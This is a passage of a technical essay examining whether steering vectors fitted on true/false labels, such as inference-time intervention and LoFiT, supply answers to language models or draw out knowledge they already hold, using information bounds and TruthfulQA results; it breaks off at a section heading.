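# Whether steering vectors fitted on truth-labelled data carry the answers into a language model

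## What a steering vector fitted on truth labels could carry

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Each layer transforms them, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next word. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to the activations while the model runs. This changes the output without changing the question or the rest of the network.

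Some researchers compute steering vectors from answers that people have marked true or false. Li, Patel and colleagues did this in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) for LLaMA, Meta's family of open models. The steered models gave more truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions about common misconceptions. The researchers described the method as closing a gap between "knowing" and "telling", meaning that the model already had the right answers and the vector got the model to state them. They wrote that their results suggest pretraining gives a language model "a world model of real-world truths".

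That may be right, but a better score is not enough to show it. The vector is fitted to labels from people who knew which answers were true, so the improvement could come from label leakage, meaning information about correct answers that enters the model through the vector and was not in the model before. (Machine-learning researchers often use "label leakage" for an overlap between training and test sets, which is a different problem.) The improvement could instead come from elicitation, which makes knowledge already in the model show in its output. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain that the difference matters for safety because someone with little data and computing power may be able to unlock a latent capability, while teaching a new one takes more information.

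### Heads, probes and vectors

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. In each layer, attention heads work in parallel to move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron processes each token separately. Both add their output to the residual stream. A LLaMA model with seven billion parameters has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in all. Each head produces 128 numbers, and a fixed matrix maps them into the 4,096 numbers of the residual stream.

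A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. Li and colleagues ran each question through the model with one of its answers, recorded every attention head's output at the last token, and trained one probe per head to distinguish true answers from false ones. Each probe multiplies the head's 128 output values by 128 learned weights, sums the products, and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is true. If a probe does well on question-answer pairs outside its training set, the head's output differs systematically between true and false answers.

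The difference may not be truth. A linear classifier with 128 weights can almost always reproduce the labels of 40 pairs perfectly, even if someone assigned them by tossing a coin, and 40 is about the smallest number of labelled pairs that Li and colleagues report using. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes training the same kind of probe on random labels, which only the probe itself can learn, and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The remainder is called selectivity. High selectivity rules out a probe that fits anything, but a probe can still achieve it by detecting some property that merely accompanies truth in the labelled set.

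*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes two common ways to make a steering vector from labelled activations: using the weights of a classifier, or probe, and subtracting the average activation of one class from that of the other. With truth labels, the subtraction gives the mass mean shift, which points from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones. Li and colleagues found that this shift worked better than the probe's weights. They picked the attention heads with the most accurate probes, scaled each head's direction by how widely activations spread along it, multiplied by a strength setting, and added the result at every token the model generated.

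### Memorised answers, regularities and pointers

One TruthfulQA question is about what shape scholars once thought the Earth was, and its reference answer is that they thought it was round. Suppose a steered model starts answering it correctly.

The vector might hold the answers to particular training questions, a form of leakage called answer memorisation. This would raise the score on those questions but would not change it on unrelated ones.

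The vector might instead hold regularities of the labelled set as a whole, such as common answers or cautious phrasing, that also help on unseen questions. This is distributional leakage. For example, the true answer in a collection of misconceptions is often a denial, so a vector that pushes the model towards denying things will correct many errors, including on questions that nobody labelled.

TruthfulQA has such regularities. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, reports that a simple decision tree can reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. *New improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, a response from the benchmark's team, reports that their evaluations in 2021 and 2022 had suggested models were not exploiting such shortcuts to any significant degree. The team also released a version with two options per question, matched in format and length where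 possible. According to *judging by the cover*, a logistic regression on six surface features, including opening negations, hedging and word count, still separates true from false answers in the two-option version without seeing the question. These results don't prove that any given steering vector uses those cues, but a procedure that looks for whatever separates the two classes could pick them up as well as truth.

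The remaining possibility is that the vector holds only a pointer. The model may already compute a feature that distinguishes accurate statements from popular ones while the feature has too little influence on what it writes. The vector then strengthens the feature, and the content of each answer comes from the model's own weights. A pointer can be very small. Li and colleagues also tried contrast-consistent search, a method that finds a candidate truth direction without truth labels but cannot determine which end is "true", and they used labels to choose the end. That choice takes one bit. (In their comparison the direction did only slightly better than no steering.)

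The boundary between a regularity and a pointer is blurry, since a model could already phrase things cautiously before anyone steered it. In that case, the labels add the information that cautious answers tend to be labelled true on this set of questions. Donoway and colleagues make a related distinction between format and capability. A model picks up the expected form of an answer from few examples, and the early gain is little evidence of whether it has learned what to answer.

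### How many answers fit into n labels

Information theory puts a ceiling on memorisation. Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, measure what a trained network has stored about its labels with the quantity I(w; y | x). This is the mutual information between the fitted parameters w and the labels y when the inputs x are already known, or roughly the average number of bits by which seeing w reduces uncertainty about y. It cannot exceed the uncertainty that was there to begin with. A true-or-false label carries at most one bit, so for n labels

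I(w; y | x) ≤ H(y | x) ≤ n bits,

where H is the entropy, the uncertainty measured in bits. A steering vector is a set of fitted parameters like any other, and the bound applies to it unchanged.

An answer key for N unrelated questions with M equally likely options each contains N log₂ M bits. For 400 questions with four options each, that is 400 × 2 = 800 bits. A vector computed from 40 true/false labels holds at most 40 bits about those labels, so it cannot contain the key. If the steered model gets all 400 questions right, most of the answers came from somewhere other than the vector.

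The vector has more than enough space to store the labels. In one of Li and colleagues' settings, the shift has 128 numbers for each of 48 heads, or 6,144 numbers in total. At 16 bits per number, that is about 98,000 bits. All of TruthfulQA, reorganised into 5,918 labelled pairs, supplies at most 5,918 bits.

The bound needs some care in use.

- The count n has to include every label that influenced the intervention. Li and colleagues used labels to choose the heads and the strength as well as the directions, and those labels belong in the total.
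- The bound takes the texts as given. If a dataset contains only correct answers, the marks carry no information at all, yet the texts give everything away. TruthfulQA lists several true and several false answers per question, so the texts alone already provide a shortlist.
- "Equally likely" means equally likely given what the model already holds. If the model leans towards the right option, fewer bits will finish the job.

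Raising the score partway also takes far fewer bits than storing the full key. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove a lower bound on errors from the number of bits stored. In the example, the error rate r must satisfy H(r) + r log₂ 3 ≥ 2 − I/N, where I is the number of bits the vector holds about the key and N is the number of questions. With no information, r is at least 75%, which is guessing. With 40 bits spread over 400 questions, the minimum falls to about 58%, or some 168 correct answers instead of 100. A gain of about this size is possible because the best of a trillion randomly filled answer sheets will have around 160 answers right, and 40 bits are enough to identify that sheet.

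Ordinary truth labels are far less efficient. Suppose 40 unrelated four-option questions each have one randomly chosen option labelled true or false. A quarter of the labels reveal the answer and the rest eliminate one wrong option, so expected accuracy on these questions rises from 25% to 50%, which adds ten correct answers out of 400. A larger gain on unrelated questions would be hard to attribute to memorised labels, even where the bit count alone permits it.

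Donoway and colleagues point out that a single binary label can sometimes resolve more than one bit of uncertainty. Suppose that eight equally likely rules could govern a task, and that only one of them predicts "true" for a certain question. If the label is "true", it eliminates the other seven rules and removes three bits of uncertainty. This is compatible with the n-bit bound because the bound applies to the average. The label is "true" only one time in eight, and the expected information is about 0.54 bits. But once the label has picked out a rule that the model can already apply, the model may use that rule to answer thousands of questions. So although the bound limits how many answers the labels can supply, it doesn't limit how much a model improves.

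### Questions that nobody labelled

Most experiments fit the vector on some questions and test it on others, which allows a stronger argument. Suppose that, given the model and the texts of all the questions, the answers to the held-out questions are independent of the training labels. The vector is computed from the model, the texts, the training labels and perhaps some random numbers used in fitting. No computation on the labels can create information about something they are independent of. Given the model and the texts, the vector therefore holds zero bits about the held-out answers, however many labels were used to fit it. Donoway and colleagues work through the extreme case in which all labels are random, and find that training may memorise the labels but absorbs zero generalisable information in expectation.

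Leakage onto held-out questions must therefore come through something they share with the training questions. Two questions may be paraphrases of each other, or one answer may imply another. More often, the shared feature will be a pattern across the dataset, such as the frequent denials in TruthfulQA. A random split between training and test questions guards against answer memorisation but not against distributional leakage through any of these shared features, because both halves come from the same authors and follow the same patterns.

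Training labels can also help predict held-out answers when the vector is a pointer. If the model has a feature that tracks truth and the labels identify that feature, they help predict the test answers without adding any fact about the world to the model. The argument therefore isolates leakage only if "given the model" includes knowing which of the model's features track truth. Any dependence that remains after that is leakage. Experimenters can't condition on this knowledge in practice, so they have to look for leakage indirectly, for instance by testing a vector on questions from another source with different patterns.

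### One shift for every question

The bit counts leave out a constraint imposed by the form of the intervention. Li and colleagues point out that, however many heads they steer, the intervention amounts to adding one constant vector per layer, which they can write into the model's bias terms. The shift is therefore the same whether the question is about the shape of the Earth or tax law.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, use a more flexible edit than a steering vector in the strict sense, which adds a fixed direction at a constant strength. Their edit also adds a fixed direction, but multiplies it by a number computed from the current activations, so the push can be strong on one input and absent or reversed on the next. They note that replacing that number with a constant is possible but would make the edit less flexible.

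Even so, adding the same vector can affect different questions differently, because the later layers are nonlinear. For example, a unit in a later layer might switch on when its input passes a threshold. Adding the same positive amount to its input on every question is equivalent to lowering that threshold. The unit then switches on for questions that had left it just below the threshold, but stays off for questions that had left it far below. With many such units in many layers, one vector can reverse the answer to one question without changing the answer to a similar one.

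A constant shift could therefore hold some question-specific answers in principle, if the later layers happened to respond to it in the right pattern. It cannot set each answer separately, though. Any change that corrects one question also acts on all the others, so the fitting procedure has to find a single vector whose side effects are acceptable. The mass mean shift involves no such search. It is the difference between the mean activations for true and false answers, and each of the roughly 2,600 true answers in TruthfulQA contributes only about 1/2,600 of the true mean. Memorisation is more plausible for a vector trained directly to produce the right outputs, since training can exploit whatever the later layers do.

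### Sampling the base model

The argument that a steering vector leaks answers often starts from the base model, which is the same model without the vector. If the base model never gives the right answer, however many times it is sampled, but the steered model does, the answer seems to have come from the vector. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a question is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, and the samples are independent, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p = 0.5%, the model almost always fails on a single attempt, but pass@100 is about 39% and pass@1,000 is above 99%.

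Nobody observes p directly. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who evaluated OpenAI's programming model Codex, draw n samples per problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n, so the fraction is the share of such choices that contain no correct sample. The estimator is unbiased. Putting the observed rate c/n into the simpler formula gives values that are too low on average, because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p and errors in the estimated rate do not cancel.

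The result depends on how one samples. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 (which controls how random each token choice is) was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100, because more varied samples are more likely to include a correct one. They also used nucleus sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at every step. An answer that requires a discarded token will never be sampled, even though the model gives it some probability. On multiple-choice questions, by contrast, blind guessing among four options reaches a pass@20 of 99.7%, so the measure is useful only where a lucky guess is unlikely.

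When all n samples fail, the estimate is zero for every k up to n, but the per-sample probability of success, p, may still be above zero. Medical statisticians have the same problem when a drug trial records no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives their standard answer, the rule of three, which says that if an event does not occur in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. This limit is the value of p at which n failures in a row would have a 5% chance, and solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n for large n. If 1,000 samples all fail, the upper limit for p is about 0.3%.

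That bound is low, but a question with a true success rate of 0.2% will still produce no correct answers in 1,000 samples about one time in seven, and 10,000 samples would almost certainly contain a correct answer. The bound is also weaker for questions selected because they produced no correct answers. Among 1,000 questions that all have a true success rate of 0.3%, about 50 will produce none by chance.

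A rate of exactly zero would not settle the matter either, because it describes only what the model writes under one prompt and one sampling method. Chen and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if prompting, light fine-tuning or "model surgery" can make it perform the task, provided the technique draws on latent capabilities "rather than adding new capabilities". A steering vector is a mild form of such surgery, but the sampling was supposed to find out whether it draws on latent capabilities or adds new ones.

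## Inference-time intervention on TruthfulQA

Li and colleagues used inference-time intervention (ITI) to steer LLaMA in 2023, and researchers in 2026 still use it as a baseline for new steering methods. Li's team first compared how accurately a probe could classify answers as true or false from LLaMA-7B's activations ("knowing") with how often the model wrote true answers itself ("telling"). The probe's accuracy was 40 percentage points higher than the model's.

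That gap probably overstates how much information the model has but doesn't use in its answers, because the probe's task is easier. The probe only has to accept or reject a finished answer, while the model has to produce one. TruthfulQA also lists more false answers than true ones, so a probe that rejected everything would be right about 56% of the time. A large gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has any such information.

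### From labelled answers to a bias term

The 817 questions fall into 38 categories, including superstitions, conspiracies and advertising slogans. Each question has an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers. The researchers paired every question with each of its answers, which produced 5,918 labelled pairs. They trained the probes on four fifths of the pairs and ranked the heads by probe accuracy on the remaining fifth. Probes on many heads did no better than chance. The best, on the 18th head in the 14th layer, reached 83.3%. One large probe that read all the heads together reached only 84.4%, so a single head already contains most of the information a linear probe can find. But the difference between true and false answers isn't confined to one direction, because a second probe on the same head, forced to be orthogonal to the first, still beat chance.

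In this probing experiment the researchers split the pairs at random, so different answers to the same question could end up on both sides of the split. A probe might then be tested on a reworded version of an answer it was trained on. For the steering experiments they split by question, which prevents this.

To steer, they took the K heads with the best validation accuracy and changed the layer's computation to

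x(l+1) = x(l) + Σ_h Q_h (a_h + α σ_h θ_h).

Here x(l) is the residual stream entering layer l, a_h is the ordinary output of head h, and Q_h is the fixed matrix that maps it into the residual stream. The direction θ_h comes from the labelled data, σ_h is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and α is the strength, the same for every head. Heads outside the top K get θ_h = 0. The constant that this adds to the layer's bias is

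b(l) = α Σ_h Q_h σ_h θ_h.

The researchers swept both settings and chose K = 48 and α = 15. At every token, the activation of each chosen head is shifted 15 standard deviations from its usual value.

The researchers chose K and α with a sweep on 81 of the 817 questions that they later scored by cross-validation. Since they tuned only these two numbers, any advantage from the overlap should be small.

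### Room for the labels

The shift's 6,144 numbers hold roughly 98,000 bits. The choice of 48 heads out of 1,024 adds about 275 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible choices, C(1024, 48).

The labels contain far less information than the shift can hold. In the experiments that used 5% of the questions, the researchers had about 300 labelled pairs, which carry at most 300 bits, while the shift can hold over 300 bits per label. In two-fold cross-validation, they fitted the directions on half the questions and tested on the other half, then swapped. Each fit used about 2,960 pairs, so the shift can hold 33 bits per label. Hugging Face's *intervenable_honest_llama2_chat_7B*, a downloadable copy of the intervention for a later LLaMA model, takes up about 0.14 megabytes, which is tiny next to the model but still over a million bits.

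How the fitting uses the labels matters more than how many bits the vector can hold. In the mass mean shift, a label only determines which of the two averages an activation is included in. With about 1,300 true and 1,650 false answers in each fit, changing one label moves the shift by roughly a seven-hundredth of that activation's distance from the averages. Gradient descent, by contrast, can give extra weight to answers that are hard for the model.

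Someone with the exact vector and all 2,960 activations could probably still work out the labels, because few other ways of dividing the activations into two groups would give the same difference to the last digit. In that sense the vector does store its labels. But recovering them would require a search through possible divisions, and the model only adds the vector and continues its computation.

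Memorised answers would also do little to raise the reported scores, since the test questions were not in the training half. The exception is questions that nearly repeat each other. For example, TruthfulQA includes a question about where it rains "literally all the time" and another about where it "never ever" stops raining. Both have the same reference answer, and a random split can put one in the training half and the other in the test half. In the run that the researchers print in full, the steered model got both wrong, naming the tropical rainforest for one and the desert for the other.

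### The scores

The model answered each question by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models then classified each answer by whether it was true and whether it was informative. The main score, true*informative, multiplies the percentage of true answers by the percentage of informative ones, so a model can't score well by declining every question.

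The largest gain came on Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B. In two-fold cross-validation, its true*informative score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Vicuna's score, also from an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, rose from 51.5% to 74.0%.

For unmodified LLaMA-7B, the researchers also compared ITI with other ways to use 5% of the questions. The model scored 30.5% without help, 36.1% after fine-tuning all its parameters and 43.5% with ITI. It scored 49.5% with labelled examples in the prompt, and 51.4% with both that prompt and ITI. So the existing weights can support a score well above 30.5% without editing the activations. The source of the improvement is still unclear, because the prompt contained true answers to other TruthfulQA questions and could pass on the same regularities as a fitted vector.

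In the post announcing their paper, Li and colleagues wrote that they "show" language models have a good grasp of truth from pretraining. They were more cautious in the paper. The Decoder's *Honest LLaMA* reported that the method shows models know more than they reveal.

### Random, unsupervised and fitted directions

Replacing the fitted direction with others is a better test of what the labels contribute. The researchers did this on LLaMA-7B with two-fold cross-validation, tuning the strength separately for each direction.

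| Direction | Strength α | True*informative (%) | True (%) | Multiple choice (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2 | 32.3 | 25.8 | 0.02 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 5 | 33.4 | 34.7 | 26.2 | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8 | 36.3 | 27.0 | 0.06 |
| Mass mean shift | 20 | 42.3 | 45.1 | 28.8 | 0.27 |

The random direction gains 0.7 points, compared with 11.8 for the mass mean shift, so the improvement doesn't come from just any disturbance to the model. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) made a similar comparison within an unlearning method, a procedure for making a model lose chosen knowledge. The truth vector consistently improved TruthfulQA scores on two models, while a random vector added between 0.1 and 2.0 points.

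A weakness of the control is that the random direction hardly moved the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary web text. The mass mean shift moved them more than ten times as far, as measured by KL divergence (last column). A fair control would be a direction that changes the output just as much but is unrelated to truth, such as one that makes the model more formal.

Contrast-consistent search comes closest to finding a direction without labels, but it recovers only about a quarter of the gain. The researchers still used labels to choose the direction's sign and to build the training pairs, taking one true and one false answer to each question. If the method had matched the mass mean shift, label leakage would have been hard to defend as an explanation. The shortfall could mean that the labels add something the model lacks, or only that the unsupervised method is bad at finding the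 model's truth feature.

The probe's weights and the mass mean shift are fitted to the same labels. The probe's fit is more flexible and separates the answers well, yet steering with its weights yields barely a third of the improvement that the mass mean shift does. This counts against the simplest leakage explanation, that steering helps because the vector stores label information, since one would then expect the more flexible fit to help at least as much. The researchers suggest that the direction most correlated with truth may not be one that affects what the model writes.

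Much of the gain also depends on which heads are shifted, since shifting every head scored 35.4% at best. The choice of heads takes 275 bits to specify and gives the model no information about any particular question.

### Multiple choice and the ranking of answers

The multiple-choice test uses the probability the model assigns to each listed answer, not text it writes, and counts a question as correct if the truthful answer is the most probable. The score rose from 25.7% to 28.8%, about 25 more questions out of 817. When only 5% of the questions were used for fitting, it rose to 25.9%.

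This fits poorly with the idea that the vector releases hidden knowledge. If it did, the model should also rank true answers higher when it is given them. Instead, the shift mostly changes which answers the model writes and has much less effect on how it ranks answers it is given. Labelled examples in the prompt raised the same score to 32.5%, so there was room to improve.

But the measure is coarse, because a true answer can gain a lot of probability and still be less likely than one false answer. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities directly in a Llama model with eight billion parameters. They trained probes on several kinds of true and false statement and separated directions that work across all of them from directions that work for only one. They added each direction to the bias of one layer and asked the model 1,024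 factual questions from another benchmark. For every question, they compared the log-probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name.

Directions specific to one kind of statement widened the difference in log-probability between the correct and wrong answers by 0.05 on average. If the logarithms are natural, this raises the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general truth direction narrowed the difference by 0.07. Steering had almost no effect where the model initially preferred the wrong answer, and the largest effect where it was already confident and right. The useful directions made the wrong answer less likely and left the probability of the correct one unchanged.

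Ying and colleagues take this to mean that steering reinforces knowledge the model already has and does not flip wrong answers. The result is decent evidence that the vector doesn't supply facts, since a vector that did should help most where the model is wrong. It gives equally little support to the idea that the model has a lot of unexpressed knowledge that steering along one direction can bring out. But they steered differently from ITI, in a single layer, and tested on questions that don't target misconceptions, so ITI could still have done more on TruthfulQA.

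### More labels, other benchmarks

Li and colleagues also varied the number of training questions. Truthfulness levelled off early, and the direction found from a small sample was almost the same as the one from the full dataset. If the vector stored answers, adding labels should keep improving it, so the plateau is good evidence against answer memorisation. But the plateau doesn't show whether the vector points to a truth feature or reflects distributional leakage, because TruthfulQA's surface regularities are simple enough that a few dozen questions would also reveal most of them.

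Other benchmarks are a better test, because different people wrote their questions and memorised TruthfulQA answers could not account for gains on them. The researchers applied the directions and settings from TruthfulQA to LLaMA-7B without further tuning. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, which collects real Google queries, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, which consists of trivia questions, and from 35.71% to 40.16% on MMLU, which has exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

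Each question in the first two benchmarks came with two candidate answers, the real one and a false one that GPT-4 had written to sound as plausible as possible, so random guessing would score 50%. On Natural Questions, the base model scored only 46.6% because it chose GPT-4's false answer more often than the real one, and steering raised its score to about 50%. Anything that weakened the model's preferences would also move its score towards 50%. But that would lower the TriviaQA score, which started above 50%, and steering raised it, so weakened preferences can't be the whole explanation.

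Later results are mixed. *Truth Forest* (2023), which steers along several orthogonal truth directions, reports a change from 43.9% to 44.3% on Natural Questions with the same kind of false options. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026), ITI raises the MMLU score of Llama-3-8B from 64.7% to 67.2%. However, Mean-AcT, another steering method in the same comparison, raises it to 67.0% while barely changing the model's true*informative score, so a gain on MMLU can apparently come from steering that does little for truthfulness. Li and colleagues suspected that MMLU improved most because its questions and answers resemble TruthfulQA's in form. They report no results for a random direction on the three other benchmarks, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

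### What the steered model wrote

The prompt in these experiments instructs the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain, and one of its six worked examples uses that reply. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) reproduces instructions for human raters explaining that TruthfulQA scores the reply as truthful, because it avoids giving false information, but not as informative. The model gave this reply more often as Li and colleagues increased the strength of steering.

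At moderate strength, extra uninformative answers account for only a small part of the gain in true answers. In the run the paper prints in full, the share of true answers rose from 31.6% to 54.5%, or about 187 more questions, while the share of informative answers fell from 96.7% to 93.3%. Steering therefore raised the number of uninformative answers from about 27 to 55. Alpaca's two percentages imply that around 98% of its steered answers were informative. Vicuna's share of true answers reached 88.6%, but its share of informative answers fell further, from about 93% to 84%.

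Unlike the totals, the printed answers show that many of the improvements are denials. For the question of what happens if you walk under a ladder, the base model's answer is bad luck and the steered model's is that nothing happens. For the greatest basketball player of all time, steering changes the answer from Michael Jordan to a statement that there is no single answer. LLaMA surely contained the information needed for such replies before steering, so they look like elicitation. But a vector would also produce them if it had captured only the tendency of the labelled answers to deny the question's premise.

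The steered model's denials are sometimes false. Asked what Salieri did to Mozart, the base model answered that Salieri killed him. The steered model answered that the two were not contemporaries and that there is no evidence they ever met. The reference answer is that Mozart believed Salieri obstructed his early career, yet the steered answer is counted among those that "flipped to true".

Three categories, with 46 questions in total, test specific facts that a model cannot supply just by sounding cautious. The questions describe a lesser-known person, place or thing that shares part of its name with a famous one, such as a businessman called Elon who is not Elon Musk. The scoring marked 13 answers as false before steering and true after it, but none of the 13 steered answers gives the reference answer. Seven repeat the base model's mistake in a longer sentence, for example by expanding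 "Elon Musk" into a short biography of him. Five decline to answer or break off after one word, and the last describes a football team that doesn't fit the question. On another question in these categories, the base model correctly named the United Arab Emirates, but the steered model named the United States.

The vector, then, neither brought in names from the labels nor drew them out of the model when the benchmark asked for a particular one. This weakens both readings of the overall gain and makes the gain look less solid. The researchers checked the automatic judge against a blind human evaluation and found that it slightly overestimated truthfulness but didn't favour either version of the model. A commenter on Li and colleagues' post read the same answers and guessed that the judge gets 10–20% of them wrong. The commenter thinks much of the improvement is stylistic, with the vector making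 the model answer like a careful person who avoids TruthfulQA's traps. Such a persona doesn't require a truth direction in the model, though it works better if the model knows the facts.

### Later reruns and the missing controls

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, reran ITI on six newer instruction-following models, again fitting on half of TruthfulQA and using greedy decoding. The true*informative score rose on four of them, with the largest gains on two Gemma models (from 58.5% to 77.0% and from 27.9% to 46.3%). It fell from 56.7% to 50.9% on Llama 2 7B and from 68.9% to 68.1% on Llama 3 8B.

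They attribute the failures to refusals, but their figures don't fully support this. On Llama 2, outright refusals fell from 36.5% to 30.6% of answers, while uninformative answers of all kinds rose from 37.0% to 45.1%. On Llama 3, refusals almost disappeared and uninformative answers still increased. A single truth-fitted direction can evidently make answers uninformative in ways other than refusal. Wang and colleagues offer a broader explanation that fits these results better. They propose that true answers form several clusters in activation space, including confident statements and careful hedges, and that a fixed shift sends the model to whichever it produces most readily. Their method fits several directions per head and picks one according to the current activation. With the same labels, it gained about twice as much as ITI on average.

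Results also vary between laboratories. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, ITI lowers the score of Gemma-2-2B from 48.6% to 47.5%, whereas Wang and colleagues saw a large gain on a Gemma 2 model of the same size, from a much lower starting point. Some tests are very small. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) uses a tenth of TruthfulQA, split equally between fitting and testing. With about 40 test questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about eight points. *DISCO* (2025) has a cleaner design, with 376 questions for fitting, 171 for tuning and 243 for testing.

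No published replication of ITI appears to include a vector fitted on shuffled labels. To build this control, researchers would keep the same answers, assign the truth labels to them at random, and repeat the whole procedure. This is a stricter comparison than a random direction because the resulting vector would still come from the model's activations on real answers. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) shuffles labels on sentiment and inference data and finds that a measure of how well activations separate the classes falls to zero, but this doesn't test how a truth vector affects answers. Even on TruthfulQA, shuffling would show only that the labels matter, because it removes their link to both truth and surface patterns in the answers. Separating those two would require true and false answers that match in style.

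The other missing control is sampling. Greedy decoding gives one answer per question, and a wrong answer shows only that the right one was not on the most probable path. Suppose the model gives a popular myth a probability of 45% and the correct answer 30%. Greedy decoding could return the myth every time, while ten samples would include the correct answer 97% of the time. A vector could then improve the score by slightly shifting the probabilities of answers the model already produces often. *But what is your honest answer?* (2025) compares steering with one resampled answer, on the different task of helping a language model judge whether a response is dishonest. Steering did better (0.911 against 0.778, where 0.5 is chance), but one extra sample is weak evidence of what a thousand would contain.

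No published replication of ITI appears to report pass@k for the base model either, so it seems untested whether the base model could already produce the steered answers if sampled repeatedly. On TruthfulQA, "I have no comment" counts as true, so a single refusal among the samples would pass. Judging errors would also inflate the score. If the judge accepts one false answer in ten, a model that never gives a correct answer will still reach a pass@10 of about 65%. A sound test would need to check the samples against the reference answers, preferably on questions that ask for a specific fact.

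## Truth vectors trained by gradient descent

Li and colleagues computed their vector from averages, so no single label had much influence on it. A researcher can instead start from small random numbers and let gradient descent adjust them until the model gives the labelled true answers higher probability. The result is still the same shift for every question, but the optimiser can change any coordinate that helps fit the labels, even if true and false answers don't differ along it. ITI raised LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice score on TruthfulQA by about three points, while trained vectors have raised the scores of similar models by almost thirty.

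### How training uses a label

The two main experiments both use a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each training example consists of a question x, a true answer y⁺ and a false answer y⁻. If p_v stands for the model's probabilities with the vector v added and p_0 for its probabilities without it, then

m(v) = log [p_v(y⁺|x) / p_0(y⁺|x)] − log [p_v(y⁻|x) / p_0(y⁻|x)]

measures how far the vector has moved the model towards the true answer and away from the false one. Training minimises −log σ(β m(v)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The gradient of this loss is

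−β σ(−β m(v)) ∇m(v).

The factor σ(−β m(v)) starts at one half and shrinks towards zero as m grows. Pairs that the vector has already moved a long way therefore have almost no effect on its next update, which depends mostly on the pairs it has moved least.

Training also gives more control over individual questions. For a small vector v, m(v) is approximately g·v, where g is the gradient of m at v = 0. If v has more coordinates than there are training pairs, and the pairs' gradients are linearly independent, then for any choice of m values, one for each pair, some v produces them all. As far as this approximation holds, the optimiser can therefore correct one training question without affecting the others. A trained vector could memorise its training answers this way, but that wouldn't raise the held-out scores below.

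### LoFiT beside ITI

In *LoFiT*, Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) trained vectors for the outputs of individual attention heads, the same kind of site that ITI uses. They first gave every head a list of scaling factors A, which changes its output z to (1 + A) ⊙ z, where ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number. They trained all the scaling factors together, with a penalty that pushed most of them towards zero, and kept the K heads whose factors had the largest norm. Then they discarded the factors and trained an offset for each chosen head, which is added to the head's output at every token.

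For Llama 2 7B, they kept either 32 heads (3% of the total) or 96 (10%), which gives 4,096 or 12,288 trained numbers. The larger set is about 0.0002% of the model's parameters. Each training split has 326 TruthfulQA questions, far fewer than the trained numbers in even the smaller set.

They scored the models on TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice test, MC1, which Li and colleagues also used. The table shows accuracy in per cent. For each model, every method used the same number of heads.

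| Model | No steering | ITI | Trained offsets, random heads | Trained offsets, ITI's heads | LoFiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 31.5 | 29.7 | 55.2 | 56.7 | 60.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 28.4 | 33.4 | 46.6 | 57.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.1 | 32.7 | 54.3 | 56.5 | 56.7 |

Most of LoFiT's advantage over ITI comes from training the offsets, not from its choice of heads. On Llama 2 7B, replacing ITI's averages with trained offsets on heads chosen by ITI's method adds almost 24 points, and switching to LoFiT's own heads adds one more. Training offsets on random heads still gives most of the gain, so the training doesn't depend on using the heads where a probe classifies truth most accurately.

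Some of the gain doesn't depend on gradient descent either. Representation Engineering, which computes a vector by contrasting activations on paired prompts, reached 46.8% on Llama 2 7B in the same comparison.

DPO has an advantage on MC1 because it trains the model to rank true answers above false ones, which is what MC1 scores. But LoFiT also improved the answers the models wrote themselves. With GPT-4 as the judge, it raised Llama 2 7B's true*informative score from 33.1% to 58.9%, compared with 42.6% for ITI. It raised the 13B model's score from 36.3% to 61.2%, while ITI barely changed it.

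Training more parameters didn't help on unseen questions. On Llama 2 7B, LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, scored 52.6% with 4.19 million trained parameters, while LoFiT scored 56.3% with 12,288. Whatever transfers from the training questions to the test questions fits into a small vector.

### Results outside TruthfulQA

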